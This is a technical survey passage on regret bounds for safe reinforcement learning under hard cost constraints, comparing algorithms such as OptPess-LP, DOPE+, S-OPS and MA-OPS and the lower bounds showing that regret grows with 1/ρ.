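SOOPER keeps a cost below a threshold τ instead of keeping the reward above one. If this limit rules out the policy with the highest reward, the best allowed policy has an expected cost of exactly τ. A cautious agent cannot run that policy, because it runs only policies whose upper cost bound is at most τ, and that bound is always somewhat above the true cost. More data narrows the difference but never removes it. The agent therefore loses a little reward in every episode, and its regret depends on how much reward it loses for each unit that its expected cost is below τ.

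### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose the agent's cost bounds exceed the true costs by x. A policy with a bound of τ then has a true cost of τ − x, so the agent is in the same position as one that knows every cost exactly but has a threshold of τ − x.

To see how much reward this can cost, take the best allowed policy π⋆ and the safest policy, whose cost is τ − ρ. Before each episode, toss a coin that selects the safest policy with probability x/ρ and π⋆ otherwise. The expected cost is

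(1 − x/ρ)τ + (x/ρ)(τ − ρ) = τ − x,

so the mixture meets the lower threshold. It loses reward only when the coin selects the safest policy, and then it loses at most H. Lowering the threshold by x therefore costs at most Hx/ρ per episode. (For any such coin toss, some policy that randomises at each step has the same expected reward and cost, so the mixture counts as a policy.)

Liu and colleagues use this argument in one of their proofs, but they mix π⋆ with a policy of known cost, which replaces ρ with d. This can make the limit on lost reward much larger. With 20 steps per episode, a threshold of 10, a baseline with cost 9 and a safest policy with cost 4, lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduces the reward per episode by at most 1 if the agent can mix in the safest policy, and by at most 6 if it can mix in only the baseline.

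The bound Hx/ρ describes the worst case. To find the actual loss, plot the best achievable reward against the threshold. The mixing argument implies that this curve is concave, because an agent can always get at least the average of the rewards at two thresholds by mixing their best policies. Its slope just below τ is the Lagrange multiplier ν, the price in reward of one unit of cost. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so every policy π satisfies

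V(π) + ν(τ − C(π)) ≤ V⋆.

A policy whose cost is x below the threshold therefore loses at least νx. Applying the same inequality to the safest policy gives

ν ≤ (V⋆ − V(safest))/ρ ≤ H/ρ.

The Lagrange multiplier reaches H/ρ only if the safest policy has zero reward and the best policy has the maximum possible reward. If the limit does not affect the best policy, the multiplier is 0.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) defines a similar ratio, the Slater gap, as the reward lost by switching to a safe policy divided by that policy's margin. The threshold is also unknown in this setting, so the agent estimates it from noisy observations. The Lagrangian method still works with a pessimistic threshold, as long as some policy meets that threshold with a positive margin.

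### From one episode to the whole run

For policies that the agent keeps running, the cost bounds narrow in proportion to 1/√t. If the bounds are too high by c/√t in episode t, the agent loses at most Hc/(ρ√t) in that episode. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T, so the loss over the whole run is at most about

2Hc√T/ρ.

Unconstrained regret also grows as √T, so this penalty is multiplicative. Once the bounds are narrow, the actual loss is close to 2νc√T, which can be much less than the penalty.

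Suppose a courier firm chooses between two roads for each trip. The slow road never damages the goods. The fast road sometimes does, and the expected damage must not exceed 0.1 per trip. Each trip is one step, so H = 1, and the slow road gives ρ = 0.1. The table compares two versions of this problem, assuming for simplicity that the firm's cost bound is too high by 1/√t on trip t, regardless of which roads it has used earlier.

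| | Minor shortcut | Major shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the slow road | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward on the fast road | 0.9 | 1 |
| Damage on the fast road | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Best share of trips on the fast road | 20% | 100% |
| Reward per trip at that share | 0.58 | 1 |
| Price of one unit of damage, ν | 0.8 | 10 |
| Reward lost in 10,000 trips | 150 | 1,900 |
| Reward lost in a million trips | 1,600 | 19,900 |

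For the first 100 trips, the error in the bound is at least as large as the margin, so the firm uses only the slow road. After that it loses ν/√t per trip. In both versions, a run 100 times as long loses about ten times as much. The margin is also the same in both, and the worst-case formula gives a loss of 2,000 over 10,000 trips. That is about right for the major shortcut but 13 times too high for the minor one, where the firm gives up only a small gain by driving more carefully.

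### Constrained bandits

Researchers first analysed this problem for bandits. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano et al., 2021) studies an agent that must keep the expected cost of its choice below a threshold in every round, starting from a baseline whose cost is below the threshold by a known margin d. Zuo and Stradi report that the paper's algorithm, OPB, never violates the constraint and has regret of order √T/d, up to logarithmic factors. The accompanying lower bound is of order max{√T, 1/d²}.

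With d = 0.1 and a million rounds, the upper bound is 10,000 and the lower bound is 1,000, ignoring constants. The margin multiplies √T in the upper bound, but in the lower bound it appears only in a term that does not grow with T. The lower bound is therefore compatible with an additive penalty.

A 2025 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues refines the constant term to (1 − r)/d², where r is the baseline's mean reward. An agent needs about 1/d² observations to measure a cost to within d, and it can lose at most 1 − r in each round it spends on the baseline, because rewards are at most 1. This bound holds for sufficiently large T, and its hard cases have a baseline that is already as safe as possible, with d = ρ. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, later proved a lower bound of order √T/ρ for rewards that can change arbitrarily.

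### OptPess-LP and its successors

Work on constrained bandits had combined optimism about rewards with pessimism about costs, and Liu and colleagues applied this combination to Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) then reduced the regret bound. All three algorithms satisfy the constraint in every episode with high probability.

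| Algorithm | Optimistic about | Pessimistic about | Plays only the baseline | Leading term of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | Rewards | Costs | Until it can certify that the baseline has at least half its margin | H³√(S³AT)/d |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | Rewards and transitions | Costs | For a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/d² | H³√(S²AT)/d |
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | Rewards and transitions | Costs, with a smaller allowance for error | At the start, when it has no data on other policies | H^2.5 √(S²AT)/d |

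OptPess-LP uses one confidence radius β for each step, state and action, and β shrinks as visits accumulate. It adds (1 + HS)β to the average observed cost to get a pessimistic cost. The first β covers error in the cost itself, and the remaining HSβ covers error in the transitions, because each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by β and up to H units of future cost may depend on each of them. The estimated cost of a policy is therefore never below its true cost as long as the confidence bounds hold.

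The agent first estimates the baseline's cost in this way. It plays the baseline while the estimate is at or above the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the threshold. Afterwards, it uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with an estimated cost of at most τ.

The bonus on the reward is

(1 + HS)(1 + 4H/d)β.

Without a constraint, a bonus of (1 + HS)β would be enough. The constraint multiplies this bonus by 1 + 4H/d, which is 81 when there are H = 20 steps and the margin d is 1.

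This factor again comes from a mixture. Optimistic algorithms work because the policy they choose has an estimated value of at least V⋆. Here π⋆ often fails the cost test, so the agent cannot choose it, but it can choose a mixture of π⋆ and the baseline. If the estimated cost of π⋆ exceeds its true cost by x, a mixture that runs π⋆ with probability d/(d + 2x) passes the test. When d = 1 and x = 0.5, that probability is 1/2, and the mixture may earn only half as much as π⋆. The larger bonus makes up for this loss, so the mixture's estimated value is still at least V⋆.

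This bonus later adds to the agent's regret. The regret in an episode is at most the difference between the estimated and the true value of the chosen policy, and most of that difference is the bonus. Bonuses add up to about √T over a run, so multiplying the bonus by H/d also multiplies the regret by H/d.

OptPess-LP also has an additive penalty. In each episode of the baseline phase, it overestimates the baseline's cost by at least d/2. Over N such episodes, these errors total at most about H²√(S³AN) + H⁴S³A, so N is at most of order H⁴S³A/min{d, d²}. The agent loses up to H in each of these episodes. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the bound on N is 640 million episodes, before including constants and logarithms.

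### Optimism about transitions

Liu and colleagues did not test OptPess-LP. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, its regret grew linearly with the number of episodes for a long time. They attribute this to its pessimism about costs, which discourages exploration so strongly that the agent stays with the baseline. Li and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they compared OptPess-LP with StepMix.

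DOPE adds a second form of optimism. The agent considers all transition probabilities consistent with its data, and chooses a policy and a set of probabilities together to maximize the estimated reward. It also uses the chosen probabilities to check the cost constraint, so more policies pass. This would be unsafe on its own, because the true probabilities may lead to states with higher costs. The amount added to the estimated cost is therefore large enough to cover the difference between the chosen probabilities and the true ones.

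DOPE also uses narrower confidence intervals for next states that are very likely or very unlikely, where observed frequencies vary less. Together these changes reduce the regret bound by a factor of √S. But the bonus on the reward still contains the factor H/d, so the regret bound does too. The stated bound leaves out the regret from the baseline phase, which is at most of order S²AH⁵/d² and does not grow with T.

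Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on small simulated problems. In one, a wireless base station streams media to a device that stores up to 20 packets. At each step, the agent chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The agent tries to keep the device from running out of packets but may use the fast service for at most 5 of the 10 steps on average. The baseline was the best policy for a limit of 1 step instead of 5.

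Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint. DOPE's regret grew linearly during the baseline phase and then at a square-root rate. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly at the end because it had not explored enough. OptCMDP, which allows violations, had the lowest regret but violated the constraint by a large amount.

In experiments, DOPE had slightly lower regret with baselines whose costs were closer to the limit, even though their smaller margin d makes the bound higher. A baseline that uses more of the cost allowance usually earns more reward, so the agent loses less while following it. The results show that the bound can be a poor guide for choosing a baseline, but they are not evidence against a factor of 1/d in the worst case.

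### A smaller allowance for errors

DOPE's surcharge assumes that an error in the transition probabilities can change the remaining cost by up to H at every step. Yu and colleagues observe that this cannot happen at all H steps of the same episode. If the remaining cost had a standard deviation of H at every step, the variances would add up to H³. But the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². The variance per step therefore averages at most H, which makes the typical standard deviation at most about √H.

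DOPE+ uses this to replace the coefficient 2H in the surcharge with 8√H, which removes a factor of √H from the regret bound. If the baseline's margin d is a fixed fraction of H, the bound becomes H^1.5 S√(AT). This exceeds the unconstrained rate by a factor of √S, so the constraint increases regret by at most a factor that stays constant as episodes get longer.

The gain appears only with long episodes and long runs. The coefficient 8√H is smaller than 2H only if an episode has more than 16 steps, and at 20 steps the two are 36 and 40. The surcharge also has additional terms, one of which is 4S√(HA/T) at every step, regardless of how much data the agent has. In the example process, this term adds 800√(80/T) to the estimated cost of every policy, which exceeds the baseline's margin of 1 unless the run lasts at least 51 million episodes.

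Yu and colleagues also found a small error in DOPE's proof, which assumes that the surcharge never increases, so that once the baseline has passed the cost test, it continues to pass. But the width of DOPE's intervals depends on the observed frequencies, and it can increase when a previously rare next state turns up more often. Using a slightly wider interval that depends only on the number of visits fixes the error without changing the order of the regret.

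Zuo and Stradi give the constant term in DOPE+'s regret as S³AH⁵/d², so a baseline with a small margin increases regret at the start of the run as well as later.

### Lowering the threshold without a baseline

If no safe policy is known, the agent cannot avoid violations at first, but it can keep them from accumulating. Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires only that a strictly safe policy exists and that the agent knows its cost. The algorithm uses the Lagrange multiplier directly. In each episode it does the following:

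1. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward minus a price times the estimated cost.
2. It raises the price if the estimated cost exceeds a lowered threshold, and reduces it otherwise, though never below 0.
3. It moves the lowered threshold closer to τ.

This time the cost estimates are optimistic, and the only caution comes from the lowered threshold. The deduction from τ in episode t is about 5H²√(S³A/t), ignoring logarithms. This is large enough for later episodes to offset the earlier violations, so the total cost exceeds Tτ by at most a constant of order H⁵S³A/d². The regret has the same leading term as that of OptPess-LP, H³√(S³AT)/d. Here it follows directly from the mixing argument, since lowering the threshold by x reduces the achievable reward by at most Hx/d and the sum of the deductions grows as √T.

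This algorithm lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it, as a cumulative constraint does, and even allows a fixed excess. Its regret bound still contains the factor 1/d.

Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, lower the threshold in a process that never restarts. Their agent computes a new policy whenever it has doubled its visits to some state and action, and each time it deducts an amount proportional to √(log t / t) from the threshold. If the deduction shrank faster, violations would accumulate, and if it shrank more slowly, the agent would lose more reward than necessary. The total regret is of order √T/ρ when other quantities are fixed. The "zero" in the title means that the total violation stays bounded, but the agent can still exceed the limit early on.

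For a single limit on the average cost, their basic theorem requires the margin ρ to exceed S√A times the mixing time, which measures how long the process takes to move between states. No margin can be that large, because costs are at most 1 per step. A more realistic version of the condition assumes that the agent knows a minimum length for the run, and the required margin shrinks as this length increases.

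### Mixing by coin toss: S-OPS

OptPess-LP and DOPE begin with a long phase in which they play only the baseline policy. This phase is unnecessary for safety, because the agent knows the baseline's cost from the start and can use the gap between that cost and the limit to try other policies occasionally.

The S-OPS algorithm of Stradi and colleagues does this with a coin toss, as EpsMix does for conservative constraints. The costs come from a fixed distribution, but the losses the agent tries to minimise may change arbitrarily between episodes. The regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy that respects the limit.

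In each episode, S-OPS first chooses a candidate policy that satisfies the constraint according to optimistic cost estimates. The candidate may in fact be unsafe. The agent then computes a pessimistic estimate w of its cost, using the highest plausible cost for every state and action and the highest plausible probability of reaching each one. This estimate is never more than H. If w is at most τ, the agent runs the candidate. Otherwise it tosses a coin and plays the baseline with probability

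1 − q = (w − τ)/(w − C(π₀)),

where C(π₀) = τ − d is the baseline's cost. With the remaining probability q, it runs the candidate. The expected cost is then at most

(1 − q)C(π₀) + qw = τ.

If there are several cost limits, the agent calculates this probability for each one and uses the largest.

With a threshold of 10, a baseline cost of 9 and episodes of 20 steps, an agent without data has w = 20. It runs the candidate with probability 1/11 and the baseline otherwise. The candidate's probability rises to 1/3 when w has fallen to 12, and to 2/3 at 10.5. As with EpsMix, the guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss, not for the policy the toss selects.

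The agent always runs the candidate with probability at least d/H, so it keeps learning. Stradi and colleagues use this minimum to prove that the regret is at most of order

H³X√(AT)/min{d, d²},

up to logarithms, where X counts each state separately at every step and is therefore about HS. If the agent does not know a safe policy, it can first search for one while breaking the limit, and then run S-OPS with the policy it has found. The search takes a number of episodes that does not depend on T, apart from logarithms.

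### From 1/d² to 1/d

For margins below 1, the bound for S-OPS contains 1/d², while the mixing argument suggests 1/d. Zuo and Stradi later showed, using the same algorithm with slightly different settings, that the extra factor of 1/d comes from the proof.

Let e = w − τ be the amount by which the candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds the threshold. Rearranging the formula for the coin toss gives

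(1 − q)d = qe.

The left side is the baseline's unused allowance times the probability of playing the baseline, and the right side is the candidate's possible excess times the probability of playing the candidate. Each baseline episode loses at most H, so the regret from baseline episodes is at most H times the sum of 1 − q over the run, which equals (H/d) times the sum of qe.

The earlier analysis drops the factor q on the right and bounds the sum of e by itself. This sum can be large because the agent learns about a candidate mainly by running it. If it runs each candidate with probability only d/H, the errors in its cost estimates shrink slowly, and their sum is up to H/d times as large as if it ran the candidate every time. Together with the H/d from the coin toss, this gives 1/d².

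Zuo and Stradi keep the factor q. The candidate passes the optimistic test, so e is at most the distance between its pessimistic and optimistic cost estimates. The product qe is the error the agent can expect to encounter in the episodes in which it runs the candidate. An uncertain candidate has a large e, but the agent runs it rarely, and each run provides data that reduces the error. The sum of qe is therefore at most of order HX√(AT), plus a constant, and this bound does not depend on d.

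If w = 12 and d = 1, then e = 2 and q = 1/3, and the agent plays the baseline with probability qe/d = 2/3. Without the weight q, the bound on this probability is e/d = 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The same weighting has to work for the estimated losses. The agent sees the losses of only the actions it takes and divides them by the probability of reaching them, so the estimates for a rarely executed candidate are noisy. This adds another factor of H/d, but to a separate part of the regret, so the two factors do not multiply. The new bound is

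Õ(H²X√(AT)/d + HX³A/d).

When d = 1 and H = 20, the leading term for S-OPS is 20 times smaller than before, and the improvement grows as the margin shrinks. Its constant term depends only on 1/d, compared with 1/d² for DOPE+, even though S-OPS allows the losses to change arbitrarily.

The remaining factor depends on the baseline the agent is given. A baseline with a cost of 9.9 instead of 9 makes the bound ten times as large, even though the process and its safest policy are the same. To remove this dependence, Zuo and Stradi developed MA-OPS, which searches for a safer baseline before minimising losses. This replaces 1/d with 1/ρ in the leading term.

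## Proof that the multiplied regret cannot be avoided

The bound for MA-OPS still has a factor of 1/ρ on its √T term, and several lower bounds prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case. By contrast, a closer analysis removed a factor of 1/d from the bound for S-OPS, and a smaller allowance for errors removed a factor of √H from the bound for DOPE.

### How many samples a strictly safe policy takes

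*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) makes exploration safe by giving the agent a simulator, in which it can try any action in any state as often as it likes and see a random next state. The agent knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities, and it must eventually output a policy whose reward is within ε of the best allowed policy's. Episodes never end, but each step is weighted 1 − 1/H times as much as the one before, so the total reward is still at most H.

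Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may break the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not break the limit at all. Up to logarithms, the agent needs

- H³SA/ε² samples under relaxed feasibility, and
- H⁵SA/(ε²ρ²) samples under strict feasibility.

The relaxed figure is the same as for a process with no constraint, and the strict figure is larger by a factor of (H/ρ)². With H = 20, the strict case needs about 11 times as many samples when ρ = 6 and 400 times as many when ρ = 1.

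The mixing argument explains the factor. Lowering the threshold by x can reduce the reward by Hx/ρ, so an agent that may lose only ε in reward can stay only about ερ/H below the limit. It therefore has to know the costs to within ερ/H, whereas without a constraint it only has to know the rewards to within ε. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues takes equally many samples of every state and action, tightens the threshold by an amount of order ερ/H, and solves the resulting estimated problem. In the relaxed case it loosens the threshold by 3ε/8 instead. The agent doesn't need to know ρ in advance, because about H³SA/ρ² extra samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of 2.

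To prove that the strict figure is necessary for small ε and large H, Vaswani and colleagues build a family of nearly identical processes. A tree of fixed moves leads from the start to many branches, each containing a state in which the agent's action determines the probability of staying there for another step. One process serves as the reference, and each of the others changes this probability for a single action in a single state. An algorithm that is safe and nearly optimal on the whole family must detect such a change. Detecting it takes about H⁵/(ε²ρ²) samples of the changed action, and the change could be in any of about SA state-action pairs.

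Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found the same pattern in processes that never restart, where reward and cost are measured as long-run averages per step. Let J be the largest span of any policy, where the span measures how much a policy's total depends on where it starts. Let B be the longest expected time that a policy takes to reach the states it keeps revisiting. The agent needs about SA(B + J)/ε² samples if it may break the limit by ε, and about SA(B + J)/(ε²ρ²) if it may not break the limit at all. The extra factor, 1/ρ², does not include H because the average reward per step is at most 1.

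The hard processes in this proof also have a tree, which leads to slow components where the agent typically stays for about J steps. Changing one transition probability by about ερ/J changes which policies are both safe and nearly optimal. Every such policy must use a certain action more than two thirds of the time, by a suitable measure, in the reference process and less than two thirds of the time in the changed process. The agent learns so little about the change from one sample that it needs about J/(ε²ρ²) samples for each action it checks.

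The part of the lower bound that contains J holds for any algorithm, but the part that contains B applies only to algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. The upper bounds rely on an assumption about how much discounted totals vary.

### From samples to regret

Vaswani and colleagues do not discuss regret, but their result can be converted to a regret bound. Suppose an online algorithm respects the limit and has regret of at most M√T. A policy picked at random from the T policies it used also respects the limit, and on average it loses at most M/√T. The algorithm has therefore found a strictly safe policy with ε = M/√T.

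The run uses about HT samples. This is because a discounted total is the same as the expected total of an episode that ends after each step with probability 1/H, and such an episode lasts H steps on average. HT must then be at least of order H⁵SA/(ε²ρ²). Substituting M/√T for ε shows that M is at least of order H²√(SA)/ρ, so for large T the regret in the worst case is at least of order

(H/ρ) × √(H²SAT).

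The second factor is the unconstrained rate for processes with the same transition probabilities at every step, so strict safety multiplies regret by H/ρ. The bound also applies to an online agent without a simulator, because a simulator could only make its task easier. The conversion requires the policies to respect the limit only on average, so it also covers cumulative cost constraints.

### Small violations do not help

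Stradi and colleagues bound regret directly using two bandits, each with a cost limit of 1/2. Both have a good arm with reward 1/2 and a safe arm with reward 0 and expected cost 1/2 − ρ. In one bandit, the good arm's expected cost is exactly 1/2, so the best policy always plays it. In the other, it is 1/2 + x, where x is about 0.35/√T.

After T rounds, the agent can estimate the good arm's cost only to within about 1/√T, so it cannot reliably distinguish the two bandits. To be safe in the second bandit, it must play the safe arm in a fraction of about x/ρ of the rounds. It will probably do the same in the first bandit, where this is unnecessary and loses 1/2 each time. The total loss is of order xT/ρ, or √T/ρ.

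This argument applies to any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T. It cannot be extended to algorithms whose violation grows as fast as √T, because an agent that always plays the good arm has a total violation of at most 0.35√T and loses nothing in either bandit. The published proof assumes that the agent plays the safe arm often enough in every round. A limit on the total violation guarantees this only for the sum over all rounds, but the rest of the proof uses only that sum. For the same reason, the bound still holds if rounds below the per-round limit can offset rounds above it.

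### The lower bound in both margins

The bound of Stradi and colleagues does not contain the initial margin d. Zuo and Stradi proved a bound that contains both margins. Let 0 < d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8 and T ≥ 1/(dρ). Take any algorithm that, on every problem with these margins, respects the limit in all T episodes with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/16. Then there is a bandit with three arms on which its regret is at least of order

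√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ.

Each term comes from a pair of cases, A and B, that differ only in their costs. The cost limit is again 1/2. In the borderline pair, one arm's cost is at the limit in one case and slightly above it in the other. In the swapped pair, two arms swap costs between the cases.

| | Loss, borderline pair | Expected cost, borderline pair | Loss, swapped pair | Expected cost, swapped pair |
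|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 − d | 1 | 1/2 − d |
| Arm 1 | 0 | A: 1/2 + x; B: 1/2 | 0 | A: 1/2 − ρ; B: 1/2 + 2ρ |
| Arm 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 − ρ | 0 | A: 1/2 + 2ρ; B: 1/2 − ρ |

### The borderline pair forces √T/ρ

This pair extends the construction of Stradi and colleagues by adding a baseline with its own margin. Zuo and Stradi set x = 1/(8√T), and their proof has four steps:

1. In case A, arm 1 exceeds the limit by x, and the other arms are at most ρ below it. To stay within the limit, the agent must play the other arms with a total probability of at least x/(x + ρ) in every round. Over the run, these probabilities add up to at least Tx/(x + ρ).
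2. Only plays of arm 1 help the agent to tell the cases apart. The relative entropy between two distributions measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for one over the other. Here it is at most 4x² per play, or 4Tx² = 1/16 over the whole run.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, if the total relative entropy is E, the probability of any event differs between the two cases by at most √(E/2). With E = 1/16, the difference is below 1/4. The agent must almost always play the other arms as often as step 1 requires in case A, so it also does so in case B with probability at least 3/4 − δ.
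4. In case B, arm 1 is safe and has no loss, so each play of another arm loses 1/2. The regret is at least Tx/(2(x + ρ)), which is at least √T/(32ρ).

With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, x is 0.00125. The agent has to play the other arms about 123 times and loses about 62 in reward. Over a million rounds, it loses about 624 with ρ = 0.1 and about 6,170 with ρ = 0.01.

In case B, the best policy meets the limit exactly, and one unit of cost is worth 1/(2ρ) in reward. That is half of the highest possible value, so this pair resembles the courier firm's major shortcut. The lower bound does not imply a loss this large on problems where a unit of cost is worth little reward.

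### The swapped pair forces 1/(dρ)

Zuo and Stradi use this pair when d is at most ρ/4. In each case, one of the new arms has no loss and a margin of ρ, while the other exceeds the limit by 2ρ. The agent only has to find out which is which, but it can rarely play the new arms until it does.

To see how rarely, suppose a policy plays the two new arms with total probability p and the baseline otherwise. Its expected costs in cases A and B add up to

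1 − 2d + (ρ + 2d)p.

If the policy is safe in both cases, this sum is at most 1, so p is at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). With ρ = 0.1, the agent can try a new arm in at most one round out of 6 when d = 0.01, and at most one out of 51 when d = 0.001. In all other rounds it plays the baseline and loses 1.

Each new arm's cost differs by 3ρ between the cases, so the agent needs on the order of 1/ρ² tries to tell the cases apart. It gets at most about 2d/ρ tries per round, so it needs on the order of 1/(dρ) rounds.

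To make this precise, the proof follows the agent for n rounds, where n is 1/(768dρ) rounded up. It stops earlier if the agent chooses a policy that is unsafe in either case, because from then on the agent could collect evidence much faster. Until then, each try gives a relative entropy of at most 48ρ², and the total stays below 1/8. The probability of any event therefore differs between the cases by at most 1/4.

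In case A, the probability that the agent chooses a policy that is unsafe in case A is at most δ. In case B, the probability that it chooses a policy that is unsafe in case B is also at most δ, so the probability that it chooses such a policy in case A is at most δ + 1/4. With probability at least 3/4 − 2δ, the agent therefore chooses neither kind of policy in case A and stays cautious for all n rounds. Since p is then at most 1/3, the agent loses at least 2n/3, which is at least 1/(1,152dρ).

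The two pairs together give the sum in the theorem. If d√T is at least 1/2, then √T/ρ is at least 1/(2dρ), and the borderline pair alone is enough. Otherwise, the condition T ≥ 1/(dρ) implies that d is below ρ/4, and the swapped pair applies.

The constants are small. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed loss from the swapped pair is less than 1, so the theorem describes how the penalty scales but not how large it is.

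When d = ρ, the term 1/(dρ) becomes 1/d², the same dependence on the margin that Pacchiano and colleagues found for baselines that are already as safe as possible. When much safer policies exist, the unavoidable regret is lower, because each time the learner tries a safer policy, it can also explore more afterward.

This term depends on the agent being safe from the start. If the agent could exceed the limit by a fixed total of order 1/ρ, it could try both new arms about 1/ρ² times straight away. The √T/ρ term would remain, since it applies whenever the total violation grows more slowly than √T.

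### Changing rewards are not the cause

The factor 1/ρ arises in the bounds of Stradi and colleagues and of Zuo and Stradi even though the losses in every hard case are constant across episodes. The losses are also the same in both cases of a pair, so the bounds would hold even for an agent that knew all the losses in advance. The agent also knows the baseline's cost exactly and has to learn only the costs of the other arms.

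The lower bounds therefore also apply to OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+, which assume fixed reward distributions. These bounds rule out the additive penalty that the earlier bound of max{√T, 1/d²} for constrained bandits left possible.

### MA-OPS

MA-OPS, by Zuo and Stradi, finds a safer baseline and then runs S-OPS. The search is hard because the agent does not know how large a margin is possible, and the policies it needs to test may be unsafe.

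The search uses two estimates. The optimistic margin ρ⁺ is the largest margin that any policy could have, given the data so far. The pessimistic margin ρ⁻ is the smallest margin that the policy under test could have, and is negative if that policy might break the limit. The search repeats four steps:

1. The agent looks through all policies and all plausible transition probabilities, assuming the lowest plausible costs, and picks the policy with the largest margin as its candidate. That margin is ρ⁺. As long as the confidence bounds hold, ρ⁺ is at least ρ.
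2. If the original baseline's margin d is at least ρ⁺/2, the agent keeps this baseline and ends the search.
3. It computes the candidate's highest plausible expected cost w, which gives ρ⁻ = τ − w. If ρ⁻ is at least ρ⁺/2, the candidate becomes the new baseline and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, before each episode it tosses the same weighted coin as S-OPS to choose between the candidate and the original baseline. Once the candidate has run, the agent updates its estimates and starts again.

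Whichever test ends the search, the chosen baseline has a margin of at least ρ⁺/2 and therefore at least ρ/2. The agent has to estimate ρ optimistically because it could stop early with a poor baseline if its estimate were too low.

With the earlier threshold of 10 and margins d = 1 and ρ = 6, the agent might at first have ρ⁺ = 9 and a candidate with w = 12. The agent cannot certify this candidate, so it runs the candidate with probability 1/3. Later, with ρ⁺ = 8 and w = 8, the candidate is certainly safe and the agent runs it every time. But ρ⁻ is 2, less than half of ρ⁺, so the search continues. Once ρ⁺ = 7 and w = 6, ρ⁻ is 4 and the search ends. S-OPS then starts with a margin of 4 instead of 1, which divides the leading term of its regret bound by 4.

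An earlier algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, CV-OPS, also finds a baseline with a margin of at least ρ/2 and then runs S-OPS. It starts without any safe policy and breaks the limit while it searches. The search can take on the order of 1/ρ⁴ episodes, or 1/ρ² if it uses a slightly better learning algorithm. MA-OPS needs a baseline to start with, but it respects the limit throughout.

### Why the search takes about 1/(dρ) episodes

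Call the difference ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ the gap. It measures how uncertain the agent is about the candidate. The search continues only while ρ⁻ is below ρ⁺/2, so the gap is more than ρ/2 every time a candidate runs. But each run also provides data that narrows later gaps, and over N runs the gaps add up to at most C√N, where C is about HX√A up to logarithms and X is about HS. It follows that

Nρ/2 < C√N,

so N is less than 4C²/ρ², and the gaps add up to less than 2C²/ρ.

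The agent also has to wait for the coin to select the candidate. If the candidate's pessimistic cost w is above the threshold, the baseline runs (w − τ)/d times on average before the candidate does. Since w − τ equals −ρ⁻, it is never larger than the gap. The expected number of baseline episodes is therefore at most the sum of the gaps divided by d, which is less than 2C²/(dρ). The margin d is at most ρ, so the whole search takes on the order of C²/(dρ) episodes.

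A cruder count would use only the fact that the coin always selects the candidate with probability at least d/H. That allows H/d episodes for each of the N runs, or about HC²/(dρ²) in total, which is too many by a factor of about H/ρ. The better count is smaller because the long waits occur only while the agent is very uncertain about its candidates.

The structure is the same as in the swapped pair. The agent needs about 1/ρ² exploratory runs, and about ρ/d baseline episodes per exploratory run to stay safe.

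The agent loses at most H in each episode of the search. Adding the regret of S-OPS with the new baseline gives

Õ(H²X√(AT)/ρ + H²X³A/(dρ)).

The second term does not depend on T, even logarithmically. The bound matches the lower bound in T, d and ρ up to logarithms, so a poor baseline only has to add a fixed amount to the agent's regret.

That amount can be large. For the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, d = 1 and ρ = 6, the bound for MA-OPS falls below the bound for S-OPS only after about 125 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments, so it is unclear when the search is worthwhile in practice. MA-OPS also learns nothing from baseline episodes during the search. If the agent has only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, and that bound is much too high, the agent will explore more slowly than necessary.

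### The dependence on S, A and H

The hard cases of Zuo and Stradi have one state, one step and three arms, so they do not show how the penalty grows with the size of the process. The conversion from sample numbers partly shows this by giving a lower bound of order H²√(SAT)/ρ. The leading term for MA-OPS is H³S√(AT)/ρ, which is larger by a factor of H√S, or about 63 in the example.

Some of the difference probably comes from the lower bound. Its hard processes have the same transition probabilities at every step. Without a constraint, letting these probabilities vary between steps raises the best possible rate by a factor of √H. If the same is true with a constraint, the best possible rate is H^2.5 √(SAT)/ρ.

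DOPE+ would then be within a factor of √S of the optimum whenever its baseline's margin is close to the largest possible. With fixed reward distributions, an agent could run the MA-OPS search and then switch to DOPE+ instead of S-OPS. The proof for DOPE+ would need a small extension, because it assumes that the agent knows the baseline's exact cost, while the search provides only an upper bound on it.

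Much less is known about the constant term. The upper bound is H⁵S³A/(dρ) and the lower bound is 1/(dρ), so they differ by a factor of H⁵S³A, which is 12.8 billion in the example. No result shows how much of this factor is necessary.

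## What decides whether the penalty adds or multiplies

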